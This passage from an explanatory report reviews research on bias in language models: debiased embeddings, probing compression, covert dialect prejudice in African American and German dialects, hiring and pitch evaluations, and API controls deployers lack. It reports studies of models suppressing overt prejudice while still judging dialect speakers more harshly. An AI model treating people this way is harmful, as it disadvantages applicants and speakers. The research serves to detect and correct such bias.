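Male first names also remained closer to career words, and female names to family words, in both repaired embeddings. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction can measure a word's association with gender but "does not determine it". An embedding places words according to the text around them. If "nurse" and "receptionist" appear in similar sentences that often contain "she", both words end up near "she" and near each other. Removing the gender direction undoes their closeness to "she" but leaves them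 near each other.

The high accuracies overstate the problem somewhat. The most female-leaning words included "petite" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-leaning included "rookie" and "training camp". Any embedding that distinguishes childcare from sport will help a classifier separate these words, even if it contains no stereotype. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé classifier trained on biased records could learn to favor men through such cues, but they did not train one.

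### A task without "he" or "she"

*Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (Dawkins, 2021) tested whether the leftover associations affect how a system works out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful", "they" means the nurse, which fits a stereotype about women. If the two occupations are swapped, "they" means the doctor, which goes against the stereotype. Neither sentence contains a gendered word, so a difference in accuracy between the two kinds of sentence indicates indirect bias. The test has 4,096 sentences of each kind.

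Dawkins trained the system with different embeddings, once with ordinary data and once with gender-swapped data. Each gap below is the number of percentage points by which the system did better when the stereotype helped.

| Embedding | Gender leaning recovered by a nonlinear classifier | Gap, ordinary data | Gap, with gender-swapped data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 100% | 17.4 | 6.4 |
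| Gender direction removed | 94.6% | 14.3 | 27.0 |
| GN-GloVe | 99.4% | 18.3 | 2.4 |
| Words with gender-based similarity pushed apart | 96.0% | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| Iterative null-space projection | 74.8% | 22.4 | 8.3 |

Null-space projection hid gender best. A linear classifier recovered gender from the resulting embedding with only 52.9% accuracy, although a nonlinear one still reached 74.8%. Yet this embedding had the largest gap with ordinary training data. The smallest gap came from GN-GloVe with gender-swapped data, even though a classifier could recover gender from GN-GloVe almost perfectly. With ordinary data, GN-GloVe had a gap of 18.3 points. Whether its leftover associations did harm depended largely on the system's training data.

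The system in this experiment also used a second kind of embedding, which represents each word in its context, and Dawkins did not repair those vectors. Bias could have entered through them, which might explain why repairing the other embedding achieved so little. GN-GloVe with swapped data also overcorrected on an older test that does contain "he" and "she", scoring 7 points higher when the right answer contradicted the stereotype.

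### How easily a probe learns gender

A probe's accuracy can mislead, because a probe may memorize its training examples. Orgad and colleagues therefore measured compression, which also reflects how quickly a probe learns. Imagine sending someone the gender labels of 1,000 biographies when the recipient already has the model's representation of each biography. With no other help, each label costs one bit. Compression works as follows:

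1. The sender transmits the first batch of labels at full cost, say 100 bits for 100 labels.
2. Sender and recipient train identical probes on that batch.
3. The probes' predictions make the next batch cheaper, because a label to which they give probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. Both sides retrain their probes on everything sent so far, and repeat.

If the probes give the right label a 90% probability from the second batch on, each of the remaining 900 labels costs 0.152 bits and the total is about 237 bits:

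compression = 1,000 / 237 ≈ 4.2

A score of 1 means the probe found nothing useful. If a probe needs many examples before it can detect gender, more of the labels take nearly their full code length to send, so the score is lower.

Orgad and colleagues used this measure on their occupation models, which they fine-tuned on the original biographies and on three altered versions. One version dropped biographies until each profession had as many women as men, another repeated biographies to reach the same balance, and the third removed names and gendered words. They then froze each language model and trained a new classification layer on the original biographies. They again measured bias as the correlation between a profession's share of women and the gender gap in its true positive rate.

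| Fine-tuning data | Compression of gender | Correlation before retraining | Correlation after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Biographies repeated | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Biographies dropped | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

In the model trained on fewer biographies, retraining also brought gaps in false positive rates back to roughly the level of the unrepaired model. But a measure that compares how reliable the model's predictions are for women and for men stayed low, at 1.32 compared with 9.70 for the unrepaired model.

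Compression explained more of the variation in the correlation after retraining (30%) than before it (about 5%). In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, compression explained 82% of the variation in one bias measure before retraining. Adding gender-swapped examples in that task reduced the accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 6.63 to 2.30 points. Retraining raised the gap only to 3.67 points, so most of the reduction remained.

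The occupation results also contain evidence against relying on probes. A RoBERTa network with random weights had a compression of 5.61, higher than the fine-tuned model's 4.12, even though it had learned no stereotypes. The probe presumably picked up traces of the names and pronouns in the input, which pass through even an untrained network. Low compression also did not protect the model trained without gendered words, which ended with almost the same correlation as the model trained on fewer biographies. Women made up only about 15% of the software engineers in the original data, and a new layer can learn from that skew.

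### Fairer answers, more readable bias

Mendelson and Belinkov found that improving a model's answers can even make a bias easier to detect inside the model. They studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often answer "yes" when every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "The judge advised by the lawyer resigned" and "The lawyer resigned".

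One family of repairs first trains a weak model that relies on the shortcut. The main model then learns mostly from examples that the weak model gets wrong. In one version, the loss for each example is

−(1 − p_b)^γ × log p_m

where p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the weak model and the main model give to the correct answer. With γ = 2, an example that the weak model gets right with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.01, while one to which it gives the right answer only a 20% chance has a weight of 0.64.

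On a large standard dataset, a version of this method raised accuracy on pairs where the shortcut fails from 38.9% to 74.0%, but the compression of word overlap also rose, from 3.2 to 4.9. Compression kept rising as the researchers strengthened the repair by increasing γ from 1 to 4. In six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, better-repaired models had more readable shortcuts. There were also exceptions within those combinations. On another dataset, one method improved accuracy on the hard pairs from 48.4% to 62.0% while compression fell from 4.6 to 4.2.

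A model may need to detect a shortcut to discount it, as a careful recruiter notices a prestigious college and decides to ignore it. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that it is not necessarily bad for bias to be more readable. They also studied features of datasets rather than social groups, and the two may behave differently. In Orgad and colleagues' experiments, repeating biographies made gender more readable, and removing gendered words made it less readable.

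### Testing whether the model uses what it encodes

Researchers can train a probe to detect an attribute in a model's internal representations, but the model's later layers may not use that information. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) describes its own results as evidence of "recoverability rather than causal use". To establish causal use, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes such a test for hiring, in which a reviewer swaps the model's internal concepts between two matched résumés and checks whether its assessment changes.

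Recent experiments suggest that a model can encode demographic groups well but hardly use that information. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) prompted Mistral 7B to answer surveys as members of 169 groups, such as Asian Hindus. At the best locations inside the model, the distances between groups matched the differences between real people's answers with a correlation of up to 0.63. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. The clearest causal effect involved a type of group that the model represented comparatively badly. How well this model encoded an attribute was therefore a poor guide to how much it used that attribute, at least for survey questions.

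Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a hidden bias that could affect hiring. They computed a direction for expertise by averaging a model's activations on sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracting the average for sentences by novices. A user's stated race or income could change how far the activations lay along this direction. In Gemma-2-2B, for instance, they lay further along it for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian ones. Stating a relevant profession reduced such differences in two of the three models but often increased them in the third.

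The researchers then used the direction to alter decisions on 111 résumés. Pushing Gemma-2-2B's activations toward expertise raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 24.8%. Even so, hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups in any of the models. This may be because a name shifts the activations far less than the intervention did, too little to change most yes-or-no answers. If so, a stricter acceptance rule or a pool of borderline candidates might reveal a gap. Fuentes and Mueller did not test this, and they warn only that such biases could surface.

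A probe can also miss part of what drives a decision. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) used probes to find neurons linked to race in three models, using toxic statements and clinical notes. Some clues in the notes were indirect, such as a patient's need for a Spanish interpreter. Reversing and amplifying the neurons' activity changed some biased predictions, but substantial bias remained. A deployer therefore cannot assume that removing the information its probe detects will remove all the information the model uses.

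### What later training does with the remnants

Providers usually train a language model on huge amounts of text and then train it further to follow instructions and behave well. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after this second stage. They used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". They measured a model's bias as the average difference between the log-probabilities it gives to the two versions, adjusted for length.

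The researchers added noise to the group's name to disrupt the bias, then restored the original activation at one position and layer. The effect of that activation is

(bias after restoring − bias with noise) / (original bias − bias with noise)

If noise lowers the bias from 0.10 to 0.02 and restoring one activation raises it to 0.08, that activation accounts for 75% of the effect. Yahia and colleagues also inserted activations from the earlier version of a model into the later one, and vice versa. The inserted activations restored about as much bias as the model's own. In these models, which had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the internal signals behind the stereotypes still worked after the further training.

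Hiring decisions changed much more. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared matched versions of models from before and after the second stage. The early versions hardly responded to qualifications and showed small demographic effects. Further training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates two and a half times as large. Across the fully trained models, women were 13% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more likely than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less likely than others.

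These results are hard to explain as a return of old stereotypes, since human employers in earlier experiments favored White applicants over Black ones. They suggest instead that training can teach a model to use an attribute it already encodes, in a direction nobody could have predicted from a probe. The apparent fairness of the early versions meant little, because their outputs depended little on anything in the résumé.

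Fine-tuning can also create new bias that doesn't come from remnants of the old. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models fine-tuned only on examples that were appropriate in their own context. On a separate test of gender equality, their rate of bad behavior rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, because they applied the learned behavior in situations where it was wrong. A deployer that fine-tunes a model therefore has to test it again, even if the model had no internal bias beforehand.

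There is some direct evidence that removing bias from a model before reusing it helps. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" They then used the models to make predictions about credit, employment and income, either by fine-tuning them or by feeding their representations to another classifier. Decisions became fairer in most settings without a significant loss of accuracy, and adding gender-swapped examples for the new task helped further. The study covers only men and women, and removing bias beforehand did not help in every setting.

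Earlier research had mostly found little connection between a model's internal bias and its bias after fine-tuning. Sivakumar and colleagues point out that those studies often measured the two with different tests, which can hide a real connection, and mostly used much smaller models of a different design. When they used the same measure throughout, the pattern of bias persisted after they changed the worked examples in the prompt. The correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher with 20 to 100 examples, whether stereotyped or anti-stereotyped.

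### When a deployer can ignore what remains

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Write a decision as

D = h(r(x))

where x is the prompt with the application, r(x) is the model's representation of it, and h is the rest of the calculation that leads to "yes" or "no". A probe shows that some other function of r(x) could reveal the applicant's race. As long as the deployer keeps h and r fixed, that other function decides nothing. Any effect that race has through h already appears in the decisions, where the deployer can measure it.

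An employer can therefore ignore the bias left inside the model if it never retrains the model, keeps using it for the same decision, and has tested it on applications and job descriptions like the ones it will receive. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because rewriting a job description changes x, and in Karvonen and Marks's experiments a few company details were enough to bring bias back. A probe cannot predict the size of such a gap, but a positive reading is a reason to test more varied prompts.

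Reusing a model for a new task replaces its original classifier, h, but keeps its representations. Suppose an employer uses the model's representations of employees' résumés to train a new classifier that predicts who deserves promotion, and the training data are past promotions that went mostly to men. If gender can still be read from the representations, the classifier can learn to prefer men even when no résumé states the person's sex. Balanced training data for the new task would reduce this risk, as they did in Orgad and colleagues' experiments.

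Fine-tuning can change h and r together, and then the old probe reading and decision tests no longer apply. The same is true when a provider updates a hosted model, even if the deployer has changed nothing.

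## Whether removing open prejudice removes covert bias

Providers have good reason to remove prejudice that users can see. If a model writes that Black people are lazy, raters will mark the answer down, and training on their ratings makes similar answers rarer. Raters can hardly spot the bias when a model gives a slightly worse assessment of an applicant who writes "he be working late", because the assessment mentions no group and looks unfair only when compared with the one the model would have given to the same message in standard English.

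Covert bias is unequal treatment triggered by indirect cues, such as dialect, when nobody has named the group. Researchers disagree about how much of it survives the training that removes hostile statements. If open and covert prejudice come from the same associations inside the model, weakening those associations should reduce both. But training might only teach a model to avoid hostile statements about named groups. A deployer could then see excellent answers to questions about race and still get biased decisions.

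### Judging people by their dialect

The debate started with Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They adapted an experiment from the 1960s in which people hear recordings in two dialects or languages and judge the speakers. The models read tweets in African American English (AAE) or Standard American English. One speaker says "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", for example, and the other says "I am so happy". The model then continues a sentence such as "A person who says [the tweet] tends to be", and the researchers compare the probabilities of possible next words:

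association with AAE = average of log [p(word | AAE text) / p(word | standard text)]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.3% after an AAE tweet and 0.2% after the standard version, that pair contributes log 1.5, or about 0.41. A positive average across pairs means the model links the word more strongly with AAE. The researchers used 2,019 pairs of tweets with matching meanings. They also ran the test on unpaired tweets, because people who speak different dialects often write about different topics.

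"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" (2024) tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using adjectives from surveys of American stereotypes conducted between 1933 and 2012. When the prompt named African Americans, GPT-4's top five adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When the prompt contained text in African American English but didn't mention race, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, the stereotypes prompted by dialect most resembled those in the 1933 survey and were more negative than those in any of the surveys.

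Hofmann and colleagues found that individual features of AAE, such as "finna" for something about to happen, triggered the stereotypes, and that texts with more of these features triggered them more strongly. They also tested whether a negative response to unfamiliar grammar or to dialects in general could explain the results, and found both explanations inadequate.

The researchers also had the models match speakers to 84 occupations. On average, the models linked AAE speakers less with jobs of any kind, though the effect was small. The average score of −0.046 means that a typical job title was about 4.5% less probable for AAE speakers. Psychologist, professor and economist were among the jobs with the weakest links to AAE, while cook, soldier and guard were among those with the strongest. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a single text by the defendant, the models favored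 conviction in 68.7% of cases with AAE and 62.1% with standard English. In a scenario where the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with AAE and 22.8% with standard English.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They rated each model's top five adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). For African Americans as a named group, the average rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of African American English (AAE), it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance. They conclude that feedback teaches models to conceal racism on the surface. In their data, the gap between open and covert stereotypes widened because the open ones became more positive, not because the covert ones became significantly stronger.

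Larger models understood AAE better and showed less open prejudice but more covert prejudice. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, a 2025 study, found a similar effect of size, according to AIhub's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025). The bias also persisted when the researchers compared dialect with standard German that they had artificially corrupted, which supports Hofmann and colleagues' findings on grammar.

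### Training models to find out

The commercial models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in more than human feedback. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, avoided this problem by training models themselves and measuring the same associations before and after. They started from Llama 3 8B and used three methods: direct preference optimization, the related method ORPO, and a form of reinforcement learning in which a separate reward model scores the answers. They trained on pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness.

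For each version of the model, the researchers plotted how strongly it linked a trait with AAE against how favorable people consider the trait. An unbiased model would produce a flat line at zero. Llama 3 produced a U-shaped curve, linking AAE with both very bad and very good traits and standard English with neutral ones. The curve kept much the same shape under all three methods, even when the researchers trained for three times as long or switched to other preference data. Mistral 7B started with a different curve and also kept it.

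After preference training, Llama's associations on tweets with matching meanings shifted toward AAE by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.031. Because the shift was almost uniform, the model's preferences among traits were nearly unchanged. The shift was smaller, 0.053, when the researchers first trained Llama on ordinary instructions and good answers, and they interpret this as a sign that this step hardens existing biases.

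Barnhart and colleagues also translated the preference data into African American English (AAE), in case the models had seen too little of the dialect. The overall pattern persisted, and with unpaired tweets, almost every model in the study still linked AAE with less prestigious jobs.

These experiments make it less likely that some hidden difference between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 explains the earlier result. They provide less evidence about what better data could do, because a comparison of two answers for harmlessness contains little information about how to judge a speaker's dialect. The models were also small, and the study measured associations rather than decisions. Its contrast between open and covert bias is also weaker, because the models' top traits for African Americans were negative on average even when the prompt named the group. The researchers consider that measurement noisy, however.

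Training on human feedback may even add dialect bias. *Rejected Dialects* examined reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences and then used to train other models. The reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American English (AAE) than on mainstream White English, and often scored the mainstream version of a text higher. Training a language model with such a reward model would be unlikely to stop it from treating AAE as inferior.

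### Sounding like a group and naming it

If training mainly changes how a model responds to open references to a group, the model should be least biased when a prompt names the group. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested this for users asking for help. Two open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, completed 2,219 passages from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", while others gave the instruction in AAE or Singaporean English.

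Stating a Black identity increased refusals and moved the answers further from the original Wikipedia text. Using dialect reduced refusals to almost zero and moved the answers closer to that text, but the answers were also more negative, especially on religion and politics. Haq and Saldías think safety training responds to identity words but misses the same identity when dialect signals it. The comparison is imperfect because the stated profiles included the user's sex and job, and the dialect prompts did not. The researchers also wrote the dialect phrases with a language model's help rather than collecting them from native speakers.

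Other studies found that naming the dialect made bias worse. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. Three models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as articulate, lazy and rude, either alone or next to its counterpart. The standard version got better ratings on nearly every trait even when tweets were rated alone, and the average difference for articulation was 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations. The differences grew when the tweets were rated side by side, by 52% on average in DeepSeek-V3.

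Telling the models which dialect they were reading further increased the bias in two of the three when the tweets were shown side by side, but slightly reduced it in two when each tweet was shown alone. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found more bias when the prompt named dialect speakers than when it only included their dialect.

These results may seem to contradict those of Hofmann and colleagues only because the studies named different things. Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, and providers have good reason to train models not to express racial prejudice. People often consider a dialect uneducated, and providers may have done little about that prejudice. If so, training has removed some open prejudices and left others, and a model's polite answers about race don't show how it treats dialect, whether or not the dialect is named.

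The side-by-side result matters for hiring because employers compare candidates when they make a shortlist. Karvonen and Marks had likewise found that racial gaps returned when a model could accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer that tests its model on one application at a time may therefore underestimate how biased its rankings are.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to give each AAE tweet the score the model had originally given the standard version. The bias shrank for some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time. When it rated them side by side, the bias shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Instructing the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the effect varied with the wording and from one run to the next.

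Abdullah and Orji of Dalhousie University studied dialect bias in housing. Earlier work had mostly compared AAE with Standard American English, which differ in both prestige and the race people associate with them. Abdullah and Orji added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin so that they could compare a standard and a less prestigious variety that are both associated with Black speakers. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing one meaning in all four varieties. Ten open-weight models rated the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbor or roommate, producing over half a million scores for words such as "trustworthy" and "shady". The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

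In an interview with Smith (2026), *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Abdullah says that this bias is in the probabilities a model gives to words rather than in its final text, so ordinary tests of outputs will miss it. An employer who sees only "yes" or "no" could therefore overlook the bias. But a small change in probability harms an applicant only if it changes a decision, as it can when the deployer ranks people by those probabilities.

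Dialect gaps may also have several causes. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found them at every stage of building a language model, and reported that individual repairs reduced particular disparities but did not close the underlying gap.

### When a model does not register race

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligned but Blind* that training can make implicit bias worse by making a model less aware of race. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after the training that makes a model helpful and harmless. In explicit prompts, they asked whether the model agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In implicit prompts, they had the model pair the words itself. The 9,232 prompts also covered guilt and unpleasantness.

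| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Biased answers to explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Biased answers to implicit prompts (50% is neutral) | 64.1% | 91.4% |

To see how the smaller Llama 3 8B interprets "black" and "white", Sun and colleagues took its activations for these words from the implicit prompts. They inserted these activations into another prompt that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or color, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In the trained version, the activations favored "color" almost exactly as much as those from prompts that were plainly about color. The untrained version treated the two meanings about equally. They infer that the trained model has learned restraint about race, but that this restraint does not take effect on the implicit prompts because the model interprets the words as colors.

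If this is right, making the model more aware of race should reduce the bias. The researchers replaced the activations for "black" and "white" with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white", and biased pairings in the trained 8B model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Changes to early layers helped most, and changes after layer 18 did little. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples in which ambiguous questions about black and white received answers about race reduced biased pairings to 42.4%. The paper calls this a 54.9% reduction, but the figure is in percentage points. Because 50% is neutral, the model ended up leaning slightly the other way.

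Fine-tuning only the early layers worked as well on this test as fine-tuning all layers, and did less damage. The model then failed to give a clear answer to 3.7% of the questions on another bias benchmark, compared with 16.8% after fine-tuning all layers and 0.7% before any fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning result is weaker evidence about internal representations than the first experiment, because some of the training answers also described discrimination and could have taught the model to talk about fairness as well as to recognize race. The argument also combines results from different models. The 70B model showed the low rate of explicit bias, but the researchers changed the representation in a trained 8B model, which gave biased answers to 61.1% of explicit prompts.

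A more basic doubt concerns what the test measures. A model that pairs "black" with "guilty" may be reproducing the old use of "black" for bad and "white" for good, much as Apsel and Jones suspected of "dark" and "light". Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the trained 70B model made the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time. A hiring model usually receives names, and the training seems to have worked for those. The increase to 91.4% therefore applies to ambiguous words and can't be generalized to every indirect sign of a person's race.

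The study is still evidence against the idea that erasing an attribute is always the more thorough repair. Suppose a model lowers an applicant's rating by 6 points because it links their dialect with poor education, then adds 4 points when it detects that the applicant is Black, for a net loss of 2 points. An edit that erases race from the model removes the correction but leaves the link between dialect and education, so the penalty grows to 6 points even though a probe for race would indicate that the edit had worked.

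Erasure helped in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments because the models were apparently favoring candidates on the basis of race itself. So whether an edit helps depends on whether the model uses the attribute to discriminate or to counteract a prejudice that affects the decision in another way. Applying their edit and then comparing the model's decisions on the same applications in two dialects could show which is happening.

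### Startup pitches and symbolic compliance

Botelho and Wang (2026), in *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?*, studied judgments closer to real business decisions. They had GPT evaluate startup pitches that were identical except for the founder's name, which suggested a gender and race. Across 26,000 evaluations, GPT did not systematically give lower scores to founders from underrepresented minorities. It ranked these founders last less often, but they were no more likely to win.

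A second set of experiments gave GPT a simulated human opinion along with the pitch. Some opinions were openly biased against the founder's identity, while others expressed the bias as neutral business criticism. GPT corrected the open bias more readily, but still only to a limited extent. Botelho and Wang call this symbolic compliance: the model suppresses overt discrimination without substantially changing how it evaluates people. It avoids visible insults such as a last-place ranking, but still chooses first place the same way.

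The ranking result also has a less troubling interpretation. If GPT ranks three identical pitches fairly, each founder should come first a third of the time and last a third of the time. If a minority founder comes first 33% of the time, second 42% and last 25%, the chance of winning is fair, and the only unequal treatment is a mild advantage from coming last less often. A higher chance of winning with an identical pitch would have been favoritism. An earlier summary of the study says that GPT "even modestly supported" minority founders.

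The second set of experiments is better evidence for symbolic compliance, because it shows GPT responding to the form of a biased opinion. Even here, some caution by the model would be sensible, since an evaluator who reads that a founder's market is too small cannot know that prejudice inspired the remark, and the remark may be correct. Separating prejudice from reasonable deference would require attaching the same criticism to founders of different groups and checking whether GPT gives it more weight for some than for others.

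### Do associations predict decisions?

Much of the evidence for covert bias comes from tests in which a model chooses or rates words, and critics can reasonably doubt that the results predict how it treats people. Fuentes and Mueller, for instance, found biased signals of expertise inside models whose hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. Apsel and Jones gave a similar warning about the weaker word associations that reasoning produced.

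| Study | What the models did | Decisions about people? |
|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Linked speakers with traits and jobs, chose verdicts and sentences | Yes, hypothetical |
| *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* | Linked speakers with adjectives, made decisions about them | Yes |
| Botelho and Wang | Scored and ranked pitches | Yes, but with names rather than dialect |
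| Barnhart and colleagues | Linked speakers with traits and jobs | No |
| Kondapally and colleagues | Rated tweets on traits | No |
| Abdullah and Orji | Linked speakers with traits in housing scenarios | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Paired words, answered questions about stereotypes | No |
| Haq and Saldías | Completed passages for users | No |

The German study is the most direct answer to the critics, because it tested associations and decisions together and every model showed the bias in both. The trials in Hofmann and colleagues' study support the same conclusion but exaggerate the effect dialect would have in practice, since the models had no other information to use. A résumé contains qualifications, so the applicant's dialect should matter less. Also, the study's newest model was a version of GPT-4 from 2023. The comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 measured only associations, so it cannot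 show that human feedback leaves biased verdicts or job choices unchanged.

Hiring studies that do measure decisions often find that recent models favor Black candidates, and Karvonen and Marks found this even when a college was the only cue to race. The same models could still penalize AAE, because a college name and a dialect convey different things about an applicant besides race. Suppose a model adds 3 points for a distinctively Black name and subtracts 5 for AAE. A matched-pair test that changes only the names will show a 3-point advantage for Black applicants, but applicants with those names who write in AAE will end up 2 points behind.

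## What hosted models let a deployer control

An employer that finds a dialect penalty in its screening model can try only the repairs that the provider's API allows. The newest hosted models are more restrictive in several ways than the ones they replace.

The table below shows the controls available in December 2026. The OpenAI entries come mainly from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and *Changelog*, and the Claude entries from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Some entries for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, rely on TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory's summary of OpenAI's model page. The Gemini entries rely on posts by developers. A dash marks a control whose status is unclear.

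| Control | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 2.5, 3 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching reasoning off | No | Yes | No | No | – |
| Log-probabilities | No | Only with reasoning off | Probably not | – | Withdrawn, according to developers |
| Token-level bias (raising or lowering the score of a chosen token) | – | – | – | – | – |
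| Sampling settings (how randomly the model picks tokens) | No | Only with reasoning off | Probably not | No | Temperature worked in developers' requests |
| Prefilled answers (the deployer writes the first words of the reply) | – | – | – | No | – |
| Visible reasoning | – | – | – | Thinking blocks, sometimes empty | – |
| Fine-tuning | Service closed to new customers | Service closed to new customers | No | – | – |
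| Weights | Not released | Not released | Not released | Not released | Not released |

The "probably not" entries are inferences. According to TrustList, the API rejects any request that turns off GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning. If OpenAI kept the rule it applies to GPT-6 models, log-probabilities and sampling settings are unavailable too, but the changelog entry for GPT-6.2 mentions neither. The employer might prefer GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends for everyday work. Whether Sol can run without reasoning is unclear.

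### Scores or reasoning, but not both

OpenAI lets developers request log-probabilities or set a temperature for GPT-6 models only when the reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so they never return log-probabilities.

Without log-probabilities, the employer cannot set a separate cut-off for each group or fit a small corrective classifier to the model's scores. It has only yes-or-no answers, and the method for correcting them changes the answers for some applicants chosen at random.

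The employer could switch to GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6 Luna and turn reasoning off to get the scores. But in Karvonen and Marks's experiments, asking commercial models to reason before answering removed a racial gap that a more realistic prompt had introduced. Turning reasoning off could bring such a gap back, and the employer would then be using the scores to correct a bias it had caused by turning reasoning off to get them. It should measure the gap with reasoning on and off before choosing.

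Log-probabilities would be less useful for a reasoning model even if the provider returned them. Write r for the reasoning text that the model produces before its answer. The overall chance of a "yes" is an average over all the texts it might have written:

P(yes | application) = Σᵣ P(r | application) × P(yes | application, r)

Suppose the model's reasoning favors the applicant in 60% of runs, and the probability of "yes" is then 99%. In the other 40%, it is 1%. The overall probability of "yes" is 59.8%, but the log-probability from any single run would correspond to 99% or 1%. That log-probability cannot identify this applicant as borderline, because it is measured after the model has reached a decision in its reasoning.

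### Temperature and token-level bias

Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. If token i has a raw score zᵢ, the model picks it with probability

e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. As T approaches zero, the model almost always picks the highest-scoring token. Deployers have used low temperatures to make decisions repeatable, so that two identical applications get the same answer. A third-party reference, *openai chat completions*, lists the temperature of OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 as fixed at 1.

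A deployer that cannot lower the temperature has to accept some inconsistent answers. If a model answers "yes" to an application 60% of the time, two runs on the same text will disagree 48% of the time. If the White applicant in a matched pair gets an interview and the Black applicant does not, the difference may therefore be due to chance alone. The employer can still measure bias, but it needs more matched pairs to do so, and it cannot promise any applicant a repeatable decision.

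Token-level bias adds a fixed amount b to the score of a chosen token before the model selects its output. This lets a deployer apply a decoding repair without seeing any scores. For a model that outputs only "yes" or "no" at a temperature of zero, adding b to the score for "yes" moves the cut-off from 50% to 1 / (1 + e^b). With b = 0.5, the model outputs "yes" for every applicant whose original probability of a "yes" was above about 38%. An employer could use different values of b for different groups, subject to the legal limits on separate cut-offs.

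The same third-party reference lists this setting as unsupported on the earlier reasoning models. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 doesn't mention it, so a deployer would have to send a test request to find out whether GPT-6 supports it.

### Claude's restrictions

Developers using Claude Fable 5.2 can choose among five effort levels but cannot turn reasoning off. Telling the model to answer without deliberating no longer works reliably, and in Anthropic's tests it did not stop the model from thinking at medium effort or above. Anthropic also tells developers to omit temperature and two related sampling settings because some values produce errors. Claude Opus 5.5, which costs half as much, also reasons every time.

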